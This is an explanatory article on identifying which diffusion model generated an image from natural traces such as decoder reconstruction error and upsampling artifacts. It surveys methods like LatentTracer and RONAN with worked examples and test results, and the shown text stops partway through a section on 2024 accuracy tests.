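# Natural watermarks in images from diffusion models: identifying the source model without an injected mark

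## What a natural watermark is, and the parts of the model that leave it

A natural watermark is a trace that an image generator leaves in its pictures without anyone having put it there. The trace holds no message, but an investigator who has the generator, or the right part of it, can use it to judge whether an unlabelled picture came from that generator. The term comes from *How to Trace Latent Generative Model Generated Images without Artificial Watermark?* (Wang, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024), which describes a tracing method called LatentTracer and suggests that pictures from current models are "naturally watermarked by the decoder". The decoder is the last network in such a model, and it turns a compressed array of numbers into pixels. The paper found that a decoder can usually reproduce its own pictures more closely than photographs or other models' pictures, so a very close reproduction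 is evidence of origin.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AEDR*, describe two situations that call for such tracing. A vendor may show off another company's images as the output of its own model, or a person may present a commercial model's pictures as original work. Neither has any reason to add a label. (Chao Wang, who led this paper and two more discussed below, is not the Zhenting Wang who led the work on LatentTracer.)

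### How a latent diffusion model makes an image

Most of the generators in question are latent diffusion models, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to save computing power. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and training a strong one often took hundreds of GPU-days. A latent diffusion model runs the diffusion process on a smaller array, the latent, and a separate pair of networks converts between the latent and pixels.

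*ImageTTS* (2026) lists the parts of FLUX.2-klein-base-4B, an image model used here as an example. Its text encoder, a version of the Qwen3 language model, first turns the user's prompt into arrays of numbers. The program then draws random noise in the shape of a latent. FLUX.2's latent has 32 channels and an eighth of the picture's height and width, so a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels begins as 32 × 128 × 128 = 524,288 random numbers. The finished picture has 3,145,728 colour values, six times as many.

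The backbone runs next. In this model it is a transformer network with about 3.9 billion parameters. It takes the noisy latent and the encoded prompt and predicts how to make the latent less noisy. The program applies the prediction and runs the backbone again on the result. In *DNA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated pictures with 24 models, using between 4 and 50 rounds depending on the model. Once the latent is clean, the decoder converts it into pixels in a single pass.

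LatentTracer describes the whole process as x = D(C(p, n)), where p is the prompt, n the noise, C everything that happens to the latent, D the decoder and x the picture. The user controls much of C, including the number of rounds and the sampler, which is the rule for applying each prediction. D has no such settings and always turns the same latent into the same pixels. LatentTracer concentrates on D because an investigator rarely knows the settings behind a suspect picture but can study the decoder without them.

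The encoder and decoder are trained together as an autoencoder, but the encoder isn't used when a model generates a picture from text alone. During training, the encoder E compresses a picture x into a latent E(x), the decoder D turns the latent back into a copy D(E(x)), and both networks are adjusted until the copy looks like the original. Rombach and colleagues measured the likeness with a perceptual loss, which compares features that a neural network extracts from the two pictures, and an adversarial loss, which penalises patches that a second network can tell from real ones. In one version they also added a slight penalty that pulls the latents towards a standard normal distribution, as in a variational autoencoder, and the pair is now usually called a VAE. The copy is never perfect. The reconstruction error is the distance between a picture and the version of it that a model's autoencoder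 or decoder gives back.

The backbone learns separately, from latents that the encoder has produced. The training program takes a clean latent z₀, mixes in random noise ε, and scores the backbone on how well it undoes the mixing:

- In denoising diffusion, the mixture at step t is zₜ = √ᾱₜ·z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ)·ε, where ᾱₜ falls from near 1 towards 0 as t grows. The backbone learns to predict ε.
- In flow matching, which Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX models use, the mixture is zₜ = (1 − t)·z₀ + t·ε, with t between 0 and 1. The backbone learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from picture to noise.

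In both cases the training loss is the squared difference between prediction and target. The backbone therefore learns to produce latents like those of one particular encoder, and its output is useful only with a decoder made for that kind of latent.

### One autoencoder, many models

Rombach and colleagues saw an advantage in training the autoencoder only once and reusing it for many models. As Wang and colleagues describe in *DNA*, developers typically train the autoencoder first and then freeze it, so its weights stay fixed while the backbone learns. In the FLUX.1 release, the autoencoder is a separate file that both the "dev" and "schnell" backbones require, according to *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026).

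Developers also borrow autoencoders from other projects. *Lens* (2026) trained small trial text-to-image models on several existing autoencoders and adopted FLUX.2's, which gave the best pictures and also sped up learning. *SeFi-Image* (2026) uses a FLUX.2 autoencoder that its developers fine-tuned, or trained further. The order of training also varies. In *Unified Latents (UL)* (2026), the developers train the encoder together with a diffusion model, then freeze the encoder and decoder and train a new model on the latents.

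In tracing research, a model family is a set of models with the same or nearly identical autoencoders, and each model in it is a variant. Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5 are five variants of one family. A model's name doesn't always show its family. The FLUX.1 family in *DNA*, for example, includes a model called Chroma1-HD. A trace that comes from the decoder alone can point to a family, but it cannot separate two variants that use the same decoder. The LatentTracer tests left out pairs such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 for this reason. A fine-tuned autoencoder like the one in *SeFi-Image* is a borderline case, because "nearly identical" is a matter of degree.

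### Three questions about where an image came from

Detection means determining whether an image is AI-made, verification whether one given model made it, and attribution which of several models made it. Papers do not always use these terms consistently. The LatentTracer paper, for example, calls its yes-or-no test for a single model "origin attribution". A verifier for Stable Diffusion should reject an image from FLUX just as it rejects a photograph, so a rejection does not show that an image is real.

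In verification, a belonging image is one that the model under test generated, and every other image, real or generated, is non-belonging. This definition has two versions. LatentTracer counts an image as belonging if it lies in the model's output space, the set of images that the model can produce. *DNA*, by Wang and colleagues, requires that the model actually generated that particular image. The two versions can disagree about a photograph that has been run through the model's autoencoder, because the decoder produced its pixels but the backbone was not involved. In one experiment, LatentTracer used such photographs as belonging images and distinguished them from the untouched originals with more than 97% accuracy. The decoder therefore leaves a trace even on pictures that the model did not generate in the everyday sense.

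Attribution can be closed-set or open-set. A closed-set test assumes that the true source is on the list of candidates, so it always attributes a picture from an unlisted model to a listed model that did not make it. An open-set test also allows the answer "none of these". *DNA* uses an open-set test to identify the model family and a closed-set test to identify the variant within it. The second test would assign a picture from an unlisted variant to a listed variant.

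An investigator can attribute a picture by running a verification test for each model family, but the errors add up. Under the rule in *DNA*, the investigator names a family only if exactly one family's test accepts the picture. Suppose there are six families and each test wrongly accepts 5% of pictures from other families. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five wrong families' tests reject a given picture is 0.95⁵, about 77%. Nearly a quarter of the pictures would then get no correct answer, even if the right family's test never failed.

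### Natural marks, injected marks and the word "fingerprint"

An injected watermark is a signal that somebody deliberately adds during training, during generation or afterwards, to read back later. In *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023), the operator of a diffusion model writes a pattern of rings into the frequency spectrum of the starting noise and later looks for the rings in a suspect image. In *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models* (2020), Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues hid a 100-bit string in every training image, and generators trained on those images reproduced the string in their output. Unlike a natural watermark, an injected mark can carry a chosen message, such as an identifier for each recipient of a model. Natural watermarks are available even for models whose developers never planned for tracing. Researchers often call methods that inject a mark proactive and methods that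 rely on natural traces passive.

The word "fingerprint" can mean either a natural trace or a mark that developers embed on purpose. In *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?* (2018), Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues used it for natural traces in images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models. They subtracted a denoised version of each image from the original and averaged the residuals across up to 512 images. This gave a stable pattern that differed from one network to the next, which they likened to the unique noise pattern that each camera sensor leaves in its photographs. Two years later, Yu and colleagues used the same phrase, "artificial fingerprints", for embedded marks and called the natural kind "GAN fingerprints".

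Later papers still use "fingerprint" for both natural and injected marks. *ManiFPT* (2024) defines a model's fingerprint as the set of all its artifacts, which is a natural trace. The full title of *Tree-Ring Watermarks* uses "fingerprints" for an injected one. A passage on fingerprinting in *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics* (2026) switches between the two senses within a few sentences.

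### What an investigator needs to have

Some methods train a classifier on pictures from the model and on other pictures, without access to the model. Others, such as AEDR, need the autoencoder. The investigator passes the suspect picture through the encoder and decoder and measures the reconstruction. Because a family of models shares one autoencoder, one copy per family is enough.

Telling variants apart may require running the backbone on noisy latents and reading its predictions, as the second stage of *DNA* does. The most demanding requirement is gradients, which show how a small change in the latent would change the reconstruction error. LatentTracer uses them to improve a latent step by step, so its user must be able to compute derivatives through the decoder. LatentTracer's search never runs the backbone, so a method that needs gradients does not always need backbone runs too.

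Papers use "white-box" for different levels of access. In the LatentTracer paper, Wang and colleagues use it for full access to the model, including gradients. In *AEDR*, Wang and colleagues use it when the investigator can only query the encoder and decoder. A model's developer has all of these kinds of access, and so do outsiders if the weights are public. If a commercial service keeps its weights private, outsiders have only the images.

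Whatever access the investigator has to the model, a yes-or-no decision also requires calibration images, a small set of pictures of known source used to set the detector's threshold. LatentTracer used 100 pictures from the model under test, and AEDR used 500. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* that the investigator can use samples released by the provider instead of generating them.

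### How researchers score a detector

A detector computes a number for each picture and accepts the picture as coming from the model under test if the number falls on the right side of a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of pictures from that model that the detector accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of pictures from other sources that it accepts. In one test with Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the model under test, LatentTracer accepted 480 of 500 pictures from that model and 53 of 500 from Stable Diffusion 2-base. Its true positive rate was therefore 96% and its false positive rate 10.6%.

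A false positive rate of that size matters most when belonging images are rare. If a folder holds 10 images from the model under test and 990 from the other, a detector with the same rates would accept about 10 of the first group and 105 of the second, so only about one match in twelve would be correct. Researchers therefore also report the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate such as 1%. At 1%, at most five of 500 non-belonging test images may pass the threshold.

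Both rates change with the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. If higher scores mean a better match, it equals the probability that a randomly chosen belonging image scores higher than a randomly chosen non-belonging one. Suppose two belonging images score 0.9 and 0.4, and two non-belonging images score 0.6 and 0.1. The belonging image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

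To compute average precision, the researcher ranks the images from highest score to lowest. For each image that belongs, the researcher finds the share of belonging images among those ranked at or above it. Average precision is the mean of these shares. In the same example, the order is 0.9 (belonging), 0.6 (not), 0.4 (belonging), 0.1 (not). The shares are 1 out of 1 and 2 out of 3, so the average precision is about 0.83.

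Unlike AUROC, average precision depends on how common belonging images are. With three non-belonging images at 0.6 and three at 0.1, the AUROC would stay at 0.75, but the average precision would drop to (1 + 2/5) / 2 = 0.70. The tests in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* have one belonging image in eight, so random scoring would give an average precision of about 0.125. Wang and colleagues also recomputed the figures for rarer belonging images without changing any score. AEDR's average precision on edited and compressed pictures fell from 0.51 at one belonging image in eight to 0.19 at one in 128, where random scoring would give about 0.008.

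## How a decoder leaves traces in an image

A decoder leaves a trace for two reasons. It turns a small latent into a much larger image, so it can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible images. It also enlarges the latent in fixed steps, which can leave a faint repeating pattern in the image.

### The pictures a decoder can produce

A 512 × 512 colour image consists of 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers. Stable Diffusion 1 decodes it from a latent with 4 channels and an eighth of the height and width, which makes 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. Since each latent gives only one image, the decoder's possible outputs form a surface with at most 16,384 dimensions in a space with 786,432. A point picked at random in that space almost never lies on the surface, just as a random point in a room almost never lies on a particular sheet of paper.

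The images a decoder can produce form a surface in the space of all possible images. An image from that decoder lies on its surface, apart from a small shift caused by rounding pixel values to whole numbers. A photograph usually lies some distance away, and so does an image from another decoder, because different weights give a different surface. The distance from an image to the surface is the smallest reconstruction error that any latent can achieve, which LatentTracer tries to find. The surfaces of two good decoders are still close together in places, since developers train both to reproduce photographs.

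Newer models have latents with more channels. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use 16 and FLUX.2 uses 32, all at an eighth of the image's height and width.

| Autoencoder | Latent for a 512 × 512 picture | Numbers in the latent | Pixel values per latent number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 4 × 64 × 64 | 16,384 | 48 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 | 16 × 64 × 64 | 65,536 | 12 |
| FLUX.2 | 32 × 64 × 64 | 131,072 | 6 |

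A 16-channel autoencoder could match any 4-channel one by leaving twelve channels unused, so the best 16-channel autoencoder reconstructs images at least as well as the best 4-channel one. In practice, it can use the extra channels for texture, small lettering and other detail that would not fit in four.

Extra latent channels make a small reconstruction error weaker evidence that an image came from a particular model. A model's own pictures already have a low error, so extra channels can reduce it only slightly. They can reduce the error much more on photographs and other models' pictures, which narrows the gap in which an investigator can place a threshold. An error that would be unusually low for a photograph under Stable Diffusion 1's autoencoder may be ordinary under FLUX.2's.

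Some of the gap between generated pictures and photographs should remain, because photographs contain camera noise and an autoencoder removes it. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) explain why in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*. Fine random noise does not fit into the latent, so photographs that differ only in their noise have nearly the same latent. A decoder trained to minimise squared error does best by producing the average of those photographs, in which the noise cancels out.

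As a rough guide, a linear decoder could on average reproduce about 2% (one part in 48) of the power of purely random noise from Stable Diffusion 1's latent, 8% from a 16-channel latent and 17% from a 32-channel one. Even a large latent would lose most of the noise, and Nebioglu and colleagues report that the loss of fine detail persists in FLUX.1's autoencoder. Images from other generators have no camera noise to lose, so this loss is less useful for telling two generators apart.

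### How enlargement leaves a repeating pattern

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, and the power spectrum shows how strong each wave is. Researchers usually measure a wave's frequency in cycles per pixel. The highest frequency a pixel grid can hold is half a cycle per pixel, where light and dark alternate from one pixel to the next.

Suppose a decoder doubles the length of a row of values a, b, c, d. The simplest interpolation copies each value, giving a, a, b, b, c, c, d, d. Whatever the four values are, the difference between neighbours is zero at every second step. This pattern repeats every two pixels and does not come from the content.

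The same rhythm appears in the spectrum as a ghost wave. Doubling the length of a row is equivalent to putting a zero after each value and then smoothing the result. Inserting the zeros turns a wave of frequency f into two equally strong waves, the intended one at f/2 and the ghost at 1/2 − f/2. The smoothing should remove the ghost but only weakens it. Copying each value into the gap after it multiplies a wave of frequency g by 2cos(πg). If the original wave has one cycle every eight values, the intended wave at 1/16 is multiplied by 1.96 and the ghost at 7/16 by 0.39, so the ghost has 20% of the intended wave's amplitude. Filling each gap with the average of its two neighbours multiplies by 1 + cos(2πg) instead, which reduces the ghost to 4%.

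A transposed convolution enlarges a grid by adding a scaled copy of a small set of weights to the output for each input value. Each copy is shifted from the previous one, here by two pixels. If the weights are 1, 1, 1 and the input is all ones, each copy covers three pixels and overlaps the next by one, so the output is 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on. For eight of these values, the Fourier transform is 12 at frequency zero, 4 at half a cycle per pixel and 0 everywhere else. The 4 is a spectral peak, and it appears even though the input was flat.

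The weights ½, 1, ½ would give a flat output of ones, so a network can learn to avoid the pattern. But the training loss does not require the pattern to cancel exactly, and small traces of it remain.

A decoder that enlarges by a factor of 8 typically doubles the grid three times. A pattern from the first doubling repeats every two cells, and the next two doublings stretch that interval to eight pixels. A pattern that repeats every eight pixels can have peaks in its frequency spectrum only at multiples of 1/8 of a cycle per pixel, up to 1/2. A decoder with a factor of 4 should produce peaks at multiples of 1/4.

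### Fingerprints of GANs

Much of the early evidence for these traces comes from GANs, which also build a picture by enlarging a small grid. Marra and colleagues assumed that each residual, the image minus its denoised version, is a fixed fingerprint F plus random noise W. Averaging residuals leaves F unchanged. If the noise is independent from image to image, averaging 512 residuals shrinks W by a factor of √512, or about 23.

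Marra and colleagues tested a new image by correlating its residual with a network's fingerprint. They began with two GANs, one that turned pictures of oranges into apples and one that generated kitchens. Correlations centred on zero for the wrong network's fingerprint and were clearly positive for the right one, which gave AUROCs of 0.990 and 0.998. They then compared 20 sets of GAN images and photographs from two Nikon cameras. Assigning each image to the fingerprint it matched best identified the right source for 90.3% of images. The clearest failure involved two of the five Star-GAN sets. All five came from the same weights, because Star-GAN uses a single network to make different changes to faces.

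Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018), in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, tested how small a difference between two GANs could be and still be detectable in their images. They trained ten copies of one architecture, ProGAN, on the same images, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then trained a neural network on 100,000 images per source to identify which copy, if any, had made an image. It was right for 99.1% of test images with face generators and 97.0% with bedroom generators, compared with about 9% for guessing among the eleven sources. Averaged residuals, the method of Marra and colleagues, reached 89.4% and 69.7% on the same tasks.

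In another experiment, the training sets differed by as little as one image in 100,000, and the classifier still reached 99.5% accuracy on faces. One changed image alters one training step, so every later step starts from slightly different weights. When Yu and colleagues trained two copies with the same seed and the same data, the classifier did no better than chance at telling them apart.

All ten copies had the same enlarging layers, so the position of spectral peaks could not have distinguished them. The architecture sets the spacing of the pattern, and the trained weights determine its exact form. Coarser detail also contains evidence of the source. After the researchers shrank the face images from 128 by 128 pixels to 16 by 16, a classifier still identified the right source for 87% of them. A version that classified small patches needed only 24 by 24 pixels of a face image to reach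 99% accuracy.

### Spectra of diffusion images

Many diffusion models leave peaks similar to those of GANs, despite their different design. In *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) averaged the residuals of 1,000 images from each of several generators and took the Fourier transform of each average. Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion showed clear peaks. Among OpenAI's models, GLIDE also showed clear peaks, but those of ADM and DALL-E 2 were much weaker. GLIDE has no autoencoder, so a peak by itself does not show that a latent diffusion model made an image.

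Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, compared three latent diffusion models that differed only in their training images and, in one case, the enlargement factor. The two models whose decoders had a factor of 4 produced peaks at multiples of 1/4, and the one with a factor of 8 produced peaks at multiples of 1/8, as expected from the arithmetic above. They also measured autocorrelation, which compares an image with a shifted copy of itself. For the models with a factor of 4, it showed a pattern that repeated every four pixels.

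The same study found that traces of JPEG compression can be mistaken for traces of the decoder. JPEG compresses an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves a grid with that spacing. Two diffusion models trained on bedroom photographs had learned to reproduce this grid, because all the training photographs were JPEG files saved at quality 75. A pattern that repeats every eight pixels can therefore come from the decoder, from the training data, or from saving the picture as a JPEG.

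The spectra differ in more than their peaks. In photographs, power falls smoothly with frequency, roughly as 1/f². Corvi and colleagues compared each model's images with its training photographs and found deviations from this curve between 0.2 and 0.5 cycles per pixel. The exception was a set of face photographs already resized by interpolation, which removes fine detail. Some generators matched that set well.

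Researchers can isolate the decoder's traces by passing a real photograph through an autoencoder without running the backbone. *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (2024) trains a detector on such copies. The reasoning is that every image from a latent diffusion model passes through the decoder, so a detector that has learned the decoder's traces should recognise them all. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) repeated the work with two autoencoders, one of them from Stable Diffusion 3. The copies had the same high-frequency features as images from the matching generator, and these features differed between the autoencoders. Detectors trained on one autoencoder's copies worked for generators that used it but performed poorly on others.

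Inpainting, in which a model replaces part of a photograph, gives another way to measure the decoder's share. The whole photograph passes through the autoencoder, including the unedited areas. *DiffusionPrint* (2026) examined three inpainting models and found that this alters the frequency statistics of those areas. According to Nebioglu and colleagues, the autoencoder round trip alone accounted for 97.3% of the spectral shift there, and the backbone added 1.6%. Their test held the latents of the unedited areas fixed, so the backbone's small share does not apply to fully generated images.

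### Formal definitions of a fingerprint

These studies measure fingerprints in different ways. For Marra and colleagues, a model's fingerprint is one averaged pattern, whereas for Yu, Davis and Fritz it is a list of 512 weights inside their classifier. *ManiFPT* proposes a definition that does not depend on the measuring method. It starts from the assumption that real images occupy a thin, curved surface M in the space of all possible images. For a generated image x, let x* be the closest point on M. The artifact of x is the difference

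a(x) = x − x*,

and the fingerprint of a generator is the set of artifacts of all the images it can produce.

Nobody knows M exactly, so the method uses the generator's training images in its place and takes the nearest one as x*. The comparison can use raw pixels, Fourier spectra or features from a pretrained network. A classifier then learns to identify the generator from the artifacts. For generators of small celebrity portraits, the best version identified the source of 74.7% of images correctly, compared with 63.1% for the best earlier method. For a set of 256-pixel portraits, the figures were 64.8% and 61.1%. When the artifacts were grouped by similarity, the groups best matched the generators' type of upsampling layer and training loss, which is consistent with the upsampling explanation.

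The nearest training portrait x* may show a different person from the generated image x, so x − x* contains differences in content as well as the generator's trace. The classifier has to separate the two.

Song and Itti (2025), in *Riemannian-Geometric Fingerprints of Generative Models*, keep the definition but change how they find x*. A straight line between two real images can pass through unrealistic images, so they measure distance along the curved surface instead. They train a separate VAE on real images and define the length of a path between two latents as the length of the path that the decoded images trace. x* is then the centre of mass of the nearest real images under this distance. They tested the method on 27 architectures and four sets of images, and report better attribution than earlier methods, including on generators that their classifier had not seen.

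Both definitions measure distance from real images, whereas reconstruction error measures distance from the images that one decoder can produce. *ManiFPT* shows that a generator's fingerprint contains only zeros exactly when every image it makes lies on M. Even then, the generator's decoder could fail to reproduce many real photographs, and their higher reconstruction errors would separate them from the generator's own images.

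*ManiFPT* also covers this reverse comparison, in which the generator's images take the place of M. The differences are then all zero only if the generator can produce every real image. That is very unlikely, by the counting argument, for a decoder with fewer latent numbers than pixel values.

### What a shared decoder hides and the backbone can add

Two models with the same decoder leave the same decoder trace, because the backbone affects neither the set of images the decoder can produce nor the pattern left by enlarging the latent. If two backbones produced the same latent, the final images would be identical in every pixel. The models can differ only in which latents they tend to produce. The same-seed GANs of Yu and colleagues are the extreme case, since they shared all their weights and the classifier could not tell them apart.

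Fine-tuning a decoder changes its weights, and so somewhat changes the trace it leaves. The GAN results suggest that small differences in weights can be detectable, but those networks were trained from scratch. Fine-tuning starts from a trained network and may change its weights only slightly. Marra and colleagues raised the question of fine-tuning in 2018 and left it open.

The backbone can add a trace of its own if its latents differ systematically from those of real photographs. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, looked for such a trace in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. They encoded 1,000 photographs and ran each model's backbone in reverse to add noise to the latents up to a chosen step. They then ran it forwards again and decoded the result. When they stopped well before pure noise, the new picture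 was almost identical to the photograph, but its latent had passed through the backbone.

A separate detector, trained on photographs and images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, judged the pictures using features from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network. Its average score passed the midpoint between "real" and "generated" after only a little processing by the backbone. Processing by the autoencoder alone had little effect. The detector accepted 95.5% of photographs processed this way as real, compared with 97.9% of untouched photographs.

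To find out which frequencies carried the evidence, Cozzolino and colleagues built hybrids from each photograph and its regenerated version. Hybrids with low frequencies from the regenerated version and high frequencies from the photograph tended to be classified as generated, and the opposite mixture as real. The backbone's trace therefore reaches into low and middle frequencies, whereas the autoencoder's lies mostly at high ones. *Order within Chaos* (2026) suggests that the backbone also affects high frequencies by producing too little variation there, but this is an assumption in its theoretical model, not a measurement.

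The latents also became less varied than those of the photographs after passing through the backbone. Cozzolino and colleagues divided the latents into blocks and calculated the effective number of directions in which the blocks vary. If direction j holds a share pⱼ of the total variance, this number is exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ). Four directions with equal shares give 4, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2. Both this number and the average variance were lower for the regenerated latents. The backbone therefore seems to use a smaller region of the surface that the decoder can reach.

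Much of this trace appears to be common to diffusion models. The largest version of the detector almost perfectly separated photographs from images generated by PixelDiT, a model that has no autoencoder and was not in the training set. A trace shared by many generators helps to show that an image is AI-made but does little to identify which model made it.

Identifying the source model requires a difference between backbones, which can be hard to find in the finished image. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 share an autoencoder, and in *Diffusion Model Attribution via Spectral Coupling of Denoiser Responses*, Meshram and Chandrasekaran (2026) could tell the two models' images apart only slightly better than chance from pixel values or Fourier spectra. But they could distinguish the models when they ran each backbone on noisy latents and compared the predictions.

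## Searching for a latent that reproduces the image

If a model made a picture, some latent decodes to it almost exactly. For other pictures, even the best latent usually leaves a larger error. An investigator can therefore search for the latent that best reproduces a suspect picture and measure the remaining error.

Laszkiewicz, Ricker and colleagues (2023), in *Single-Model Attribution of Generative Models Through Final-Layer Inversion*, give an example small enough to solve by hand. A single layer with the weights 0, 1, 2, 3 enlarges a 2 by 2 grid of numbers to 3 by 3. It can produce the grid with rows 0 0 1, 0 4 6 and 4 12 9, but only from the input with rows 0 1 and 2 3. If the 4 in the centre is changed to 5, no input produces the grid, because the outer eight numbers already determine all four input numbers, and these make the centre 4.

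A real decoder is not linear, and a Stable Diffusion 1 latent contains 16,384 numbers. Nobody can solve for them directly, so the investigator starts from a guess and improves it step by step.

### Why search only the decoder's input

The investigator could instead search for the prompt, noise and settings that produced the picture, but this is much harder. The settings are usually unknown, and the prompt is text, which a program cannot improve by small numerical changes. To learn how a change in the starting noise would affect the picture, the program would also have to compute derivatives back through every run of the backbone, often dozens of them.

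Every combination of prompt, noise and settings produces a latent, so a search over latents covers all the combinations. Each step of the search requires derivatives only through the decoder.

This shortcut also lets in latents that the model's own backbone would never produce, such as those of photographs passed through the autoencoder.

### RONAN: searching from a random start

*Alteration-free and Model-agnostic Origin Attribution of Generated Images* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a search method called RONAN. RONAN generates a picture from a random input and computes the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the pixels of this picture and those of the suspect picture. It then uses the gradient to change each input number slightly in the direction that should reduce the error, generates a new picture and repeats the process.

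The paper proves that if a model always gives the same output for the same input, a perfect search would find an error of exactly zero for every image that belongs to the model and an error above zero for every other image. Real searches can get stuck at a local minimum, an input that any small change makes worse even though a better input exists elsewhere.

Some pictures are also harder to reproduce than others, whatever their source. To correct for this, RONAN runs a second search on a reference model and divides the first error by the second. In one example with Stable Diffusion 2.0, a picture of a dog from the internet had an error of 0.0078 and a generated one had an error of 0.0005. On the reference model the errors were 0.029 and 0.022, so the ratios were 0.27 and 0.023.

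Most of the tests used small generators, several of them trained on photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Each test used 100 images from the generator being tested and 100 from another source. On average, RONAN was 94.2% accurate at telling a generator's images from its training images, and 95.3% accurate at telling them from images made by other architectures trained on the same data. It was also 96.5% accurate at telling apart images from two GANs of the same design, one trained on a full set of photographs and the other on 90% of that set.

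The test on Stable Diffusion 2.0 was much smaller, with 20 dog pictures from the internet and 20 that the model generated from a single prompt. RONAN accepted 18 of the generated pictures and 3 of the internet pictures. Without the reference model, it accepted 17 and 7. Forty pictures of one subject are weak evidence about a general-purpose model, and RONAN did far worse when researchers tried it on more varied pictures.

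### LatentTracer: searching from the encoder's estimate

LatentTracer searches the decoder's input and takes its starting point from the encoder:

1. Encode the suspect picture x to get a first latent, a = E(x).
2. Decode a and measure the error between D(a) and x.
3. Compute the gradient of the error and move a a small step in the direction that reduces it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the program has taken 100 steps.
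5. Accept the picture as belonging if the final error is below a threshold.

The weights of the decoder stay fixed throughout, and only the latent changes.

In the LatentTracer paper, Wang and colleagues tested the encoder's estimate on pictures they had generated themselves, whose true latents they knew. For 100 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average distance from the true latent was 1.930 for a random starting latent and 0.019 for the encoder's estimate. For Stable Diffusion 2-base, the distances were 1.844 and 0.014.

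They then compared three procedures on 500 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2-base and 500 from 1.5, with 2-base as the model under test. Using the encoder's estimate without a search left the two groups' errors overlapping, as did searching from a random start. Searching from the encoder's estimate separated the groups almost completely.

A toy decoder shows why the encoder's estimate is not enough. Suppose the latent is a single number a, and the decoder turns it into a picture of two pixels with the values a and 2a. The decoder reproduces the picture (3, 6) exactly when a = 3. The closest it can get to (3, 5) is (2.6, 5.2), when a = 2.6, which leaves a total squared error of 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.2. If the encoder returns 2.8 instead of 3 for the first picture, the decoder gives (2.8, 5.6), and the error is also 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.2, so the two pictures look like equally good matches. With a suitable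 step size, each gradient step halves the latent's distance from 3, and after five steps the first picture's error is about 0.0002. The second picture's error can't fall below 0.2.

The starting point doesn't affect the final result in this example, because the error has only one minimum. A real decoder can have many local minima, and a search that starts far away has more chances to get stuck in one. Searches also took about 400 steps to settle from a random start, but 100 from the encoder's estimate. On an A100 GPU, starting from the estimate cut the average time per picture from 88 to 22 seconds for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and from 121 to 30 seconds for Kandinsky 2.1, which has a different type of autoencoder. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* reports about 7.5 seconds for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a newer GPU.

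Even from a good starting point, 100 search steps do not reach the exact latent. Rounding colour values between 0 and 1 to 256 levels causes a mean squared error of only about 0.0000013. In the AEDR paper, Wang and colleagues report errors of around 0.0001 after LatentTracer's search on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2-base and Kandinsky 2.1. The theorem about perfect searches therefore doesn't apply, and the investigator needs a threshold above zero.

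### Setting the threshold

To set the threshold, the investigator generates 100 calibration images with the model, runs the search on each and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the final errors. Both RONAN and LatentTracer then use a formula from Grubbs' test, which the statistician Frank Grubbs published in 1950 for deciding whether the most extreme value in a sample is an outlier:

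t = μ + σ · (N − 1)/√N · √(c² / (N − 2 + c²))

Here N is the number of calibration images, and c is the value that a random draw from Student's t-distribution with N − 2 degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α/N. With N = 100 and a significance level α of 0.05, c is about 3.39. The factor in front of σ is then 9.9 × √(11.5/109.5), or about 3.2. An image passes if its error is less than 3.2 standard deviations above the mean error of the calibration images.

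If the errors of the model's own images followed a normal distribution, about 0.07% of them would lie above this threshold, so a test with 500 such images would usually miss none. When Wang and colleagues tested LatentTracer against images from other models, it missed between 18 and 26 of the model's own 500 images. That is roughly 4%, or about sixty times the rate a normal distribution predicts.

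The errors must have a long upper tail, with a few pictures much harder to reproduce than the rest. Wang and colleagues suggest that complex shapes cause the misses. But 4% is high even for a long-tailed distribution, since an exponential would put only 1.5% of values above the threshold. Some misses may have occurred because the calibration and test images came from different prompts.

The significance level of 0.05 can limit only how many images that belong to the model the test misses, because the formula uses only such images. It does not limit the false positive rate, which depends on how well the decoder reproduces other pictures, and the calibration images contain no information about that. The RONAN paper encourages readers to mistake the significance level for a false positive rate, because it treats "the image does not belong" as the hypothesis to reject.

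### Accuracy in the 2024 tests

Wang and colleagues tested LatentTracer on pictures from six models: Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5, 2-base, 2.1 and XL (SDXL), and Kandinsky 2.1. They generated 500 pictures with each model, ten for each of 50 prompts from PromptHero, a prompt-sharing website. They used the same prompts for every model so that the subject of a picture gave no clue to its source. Four of the models served in turn as the model under test.

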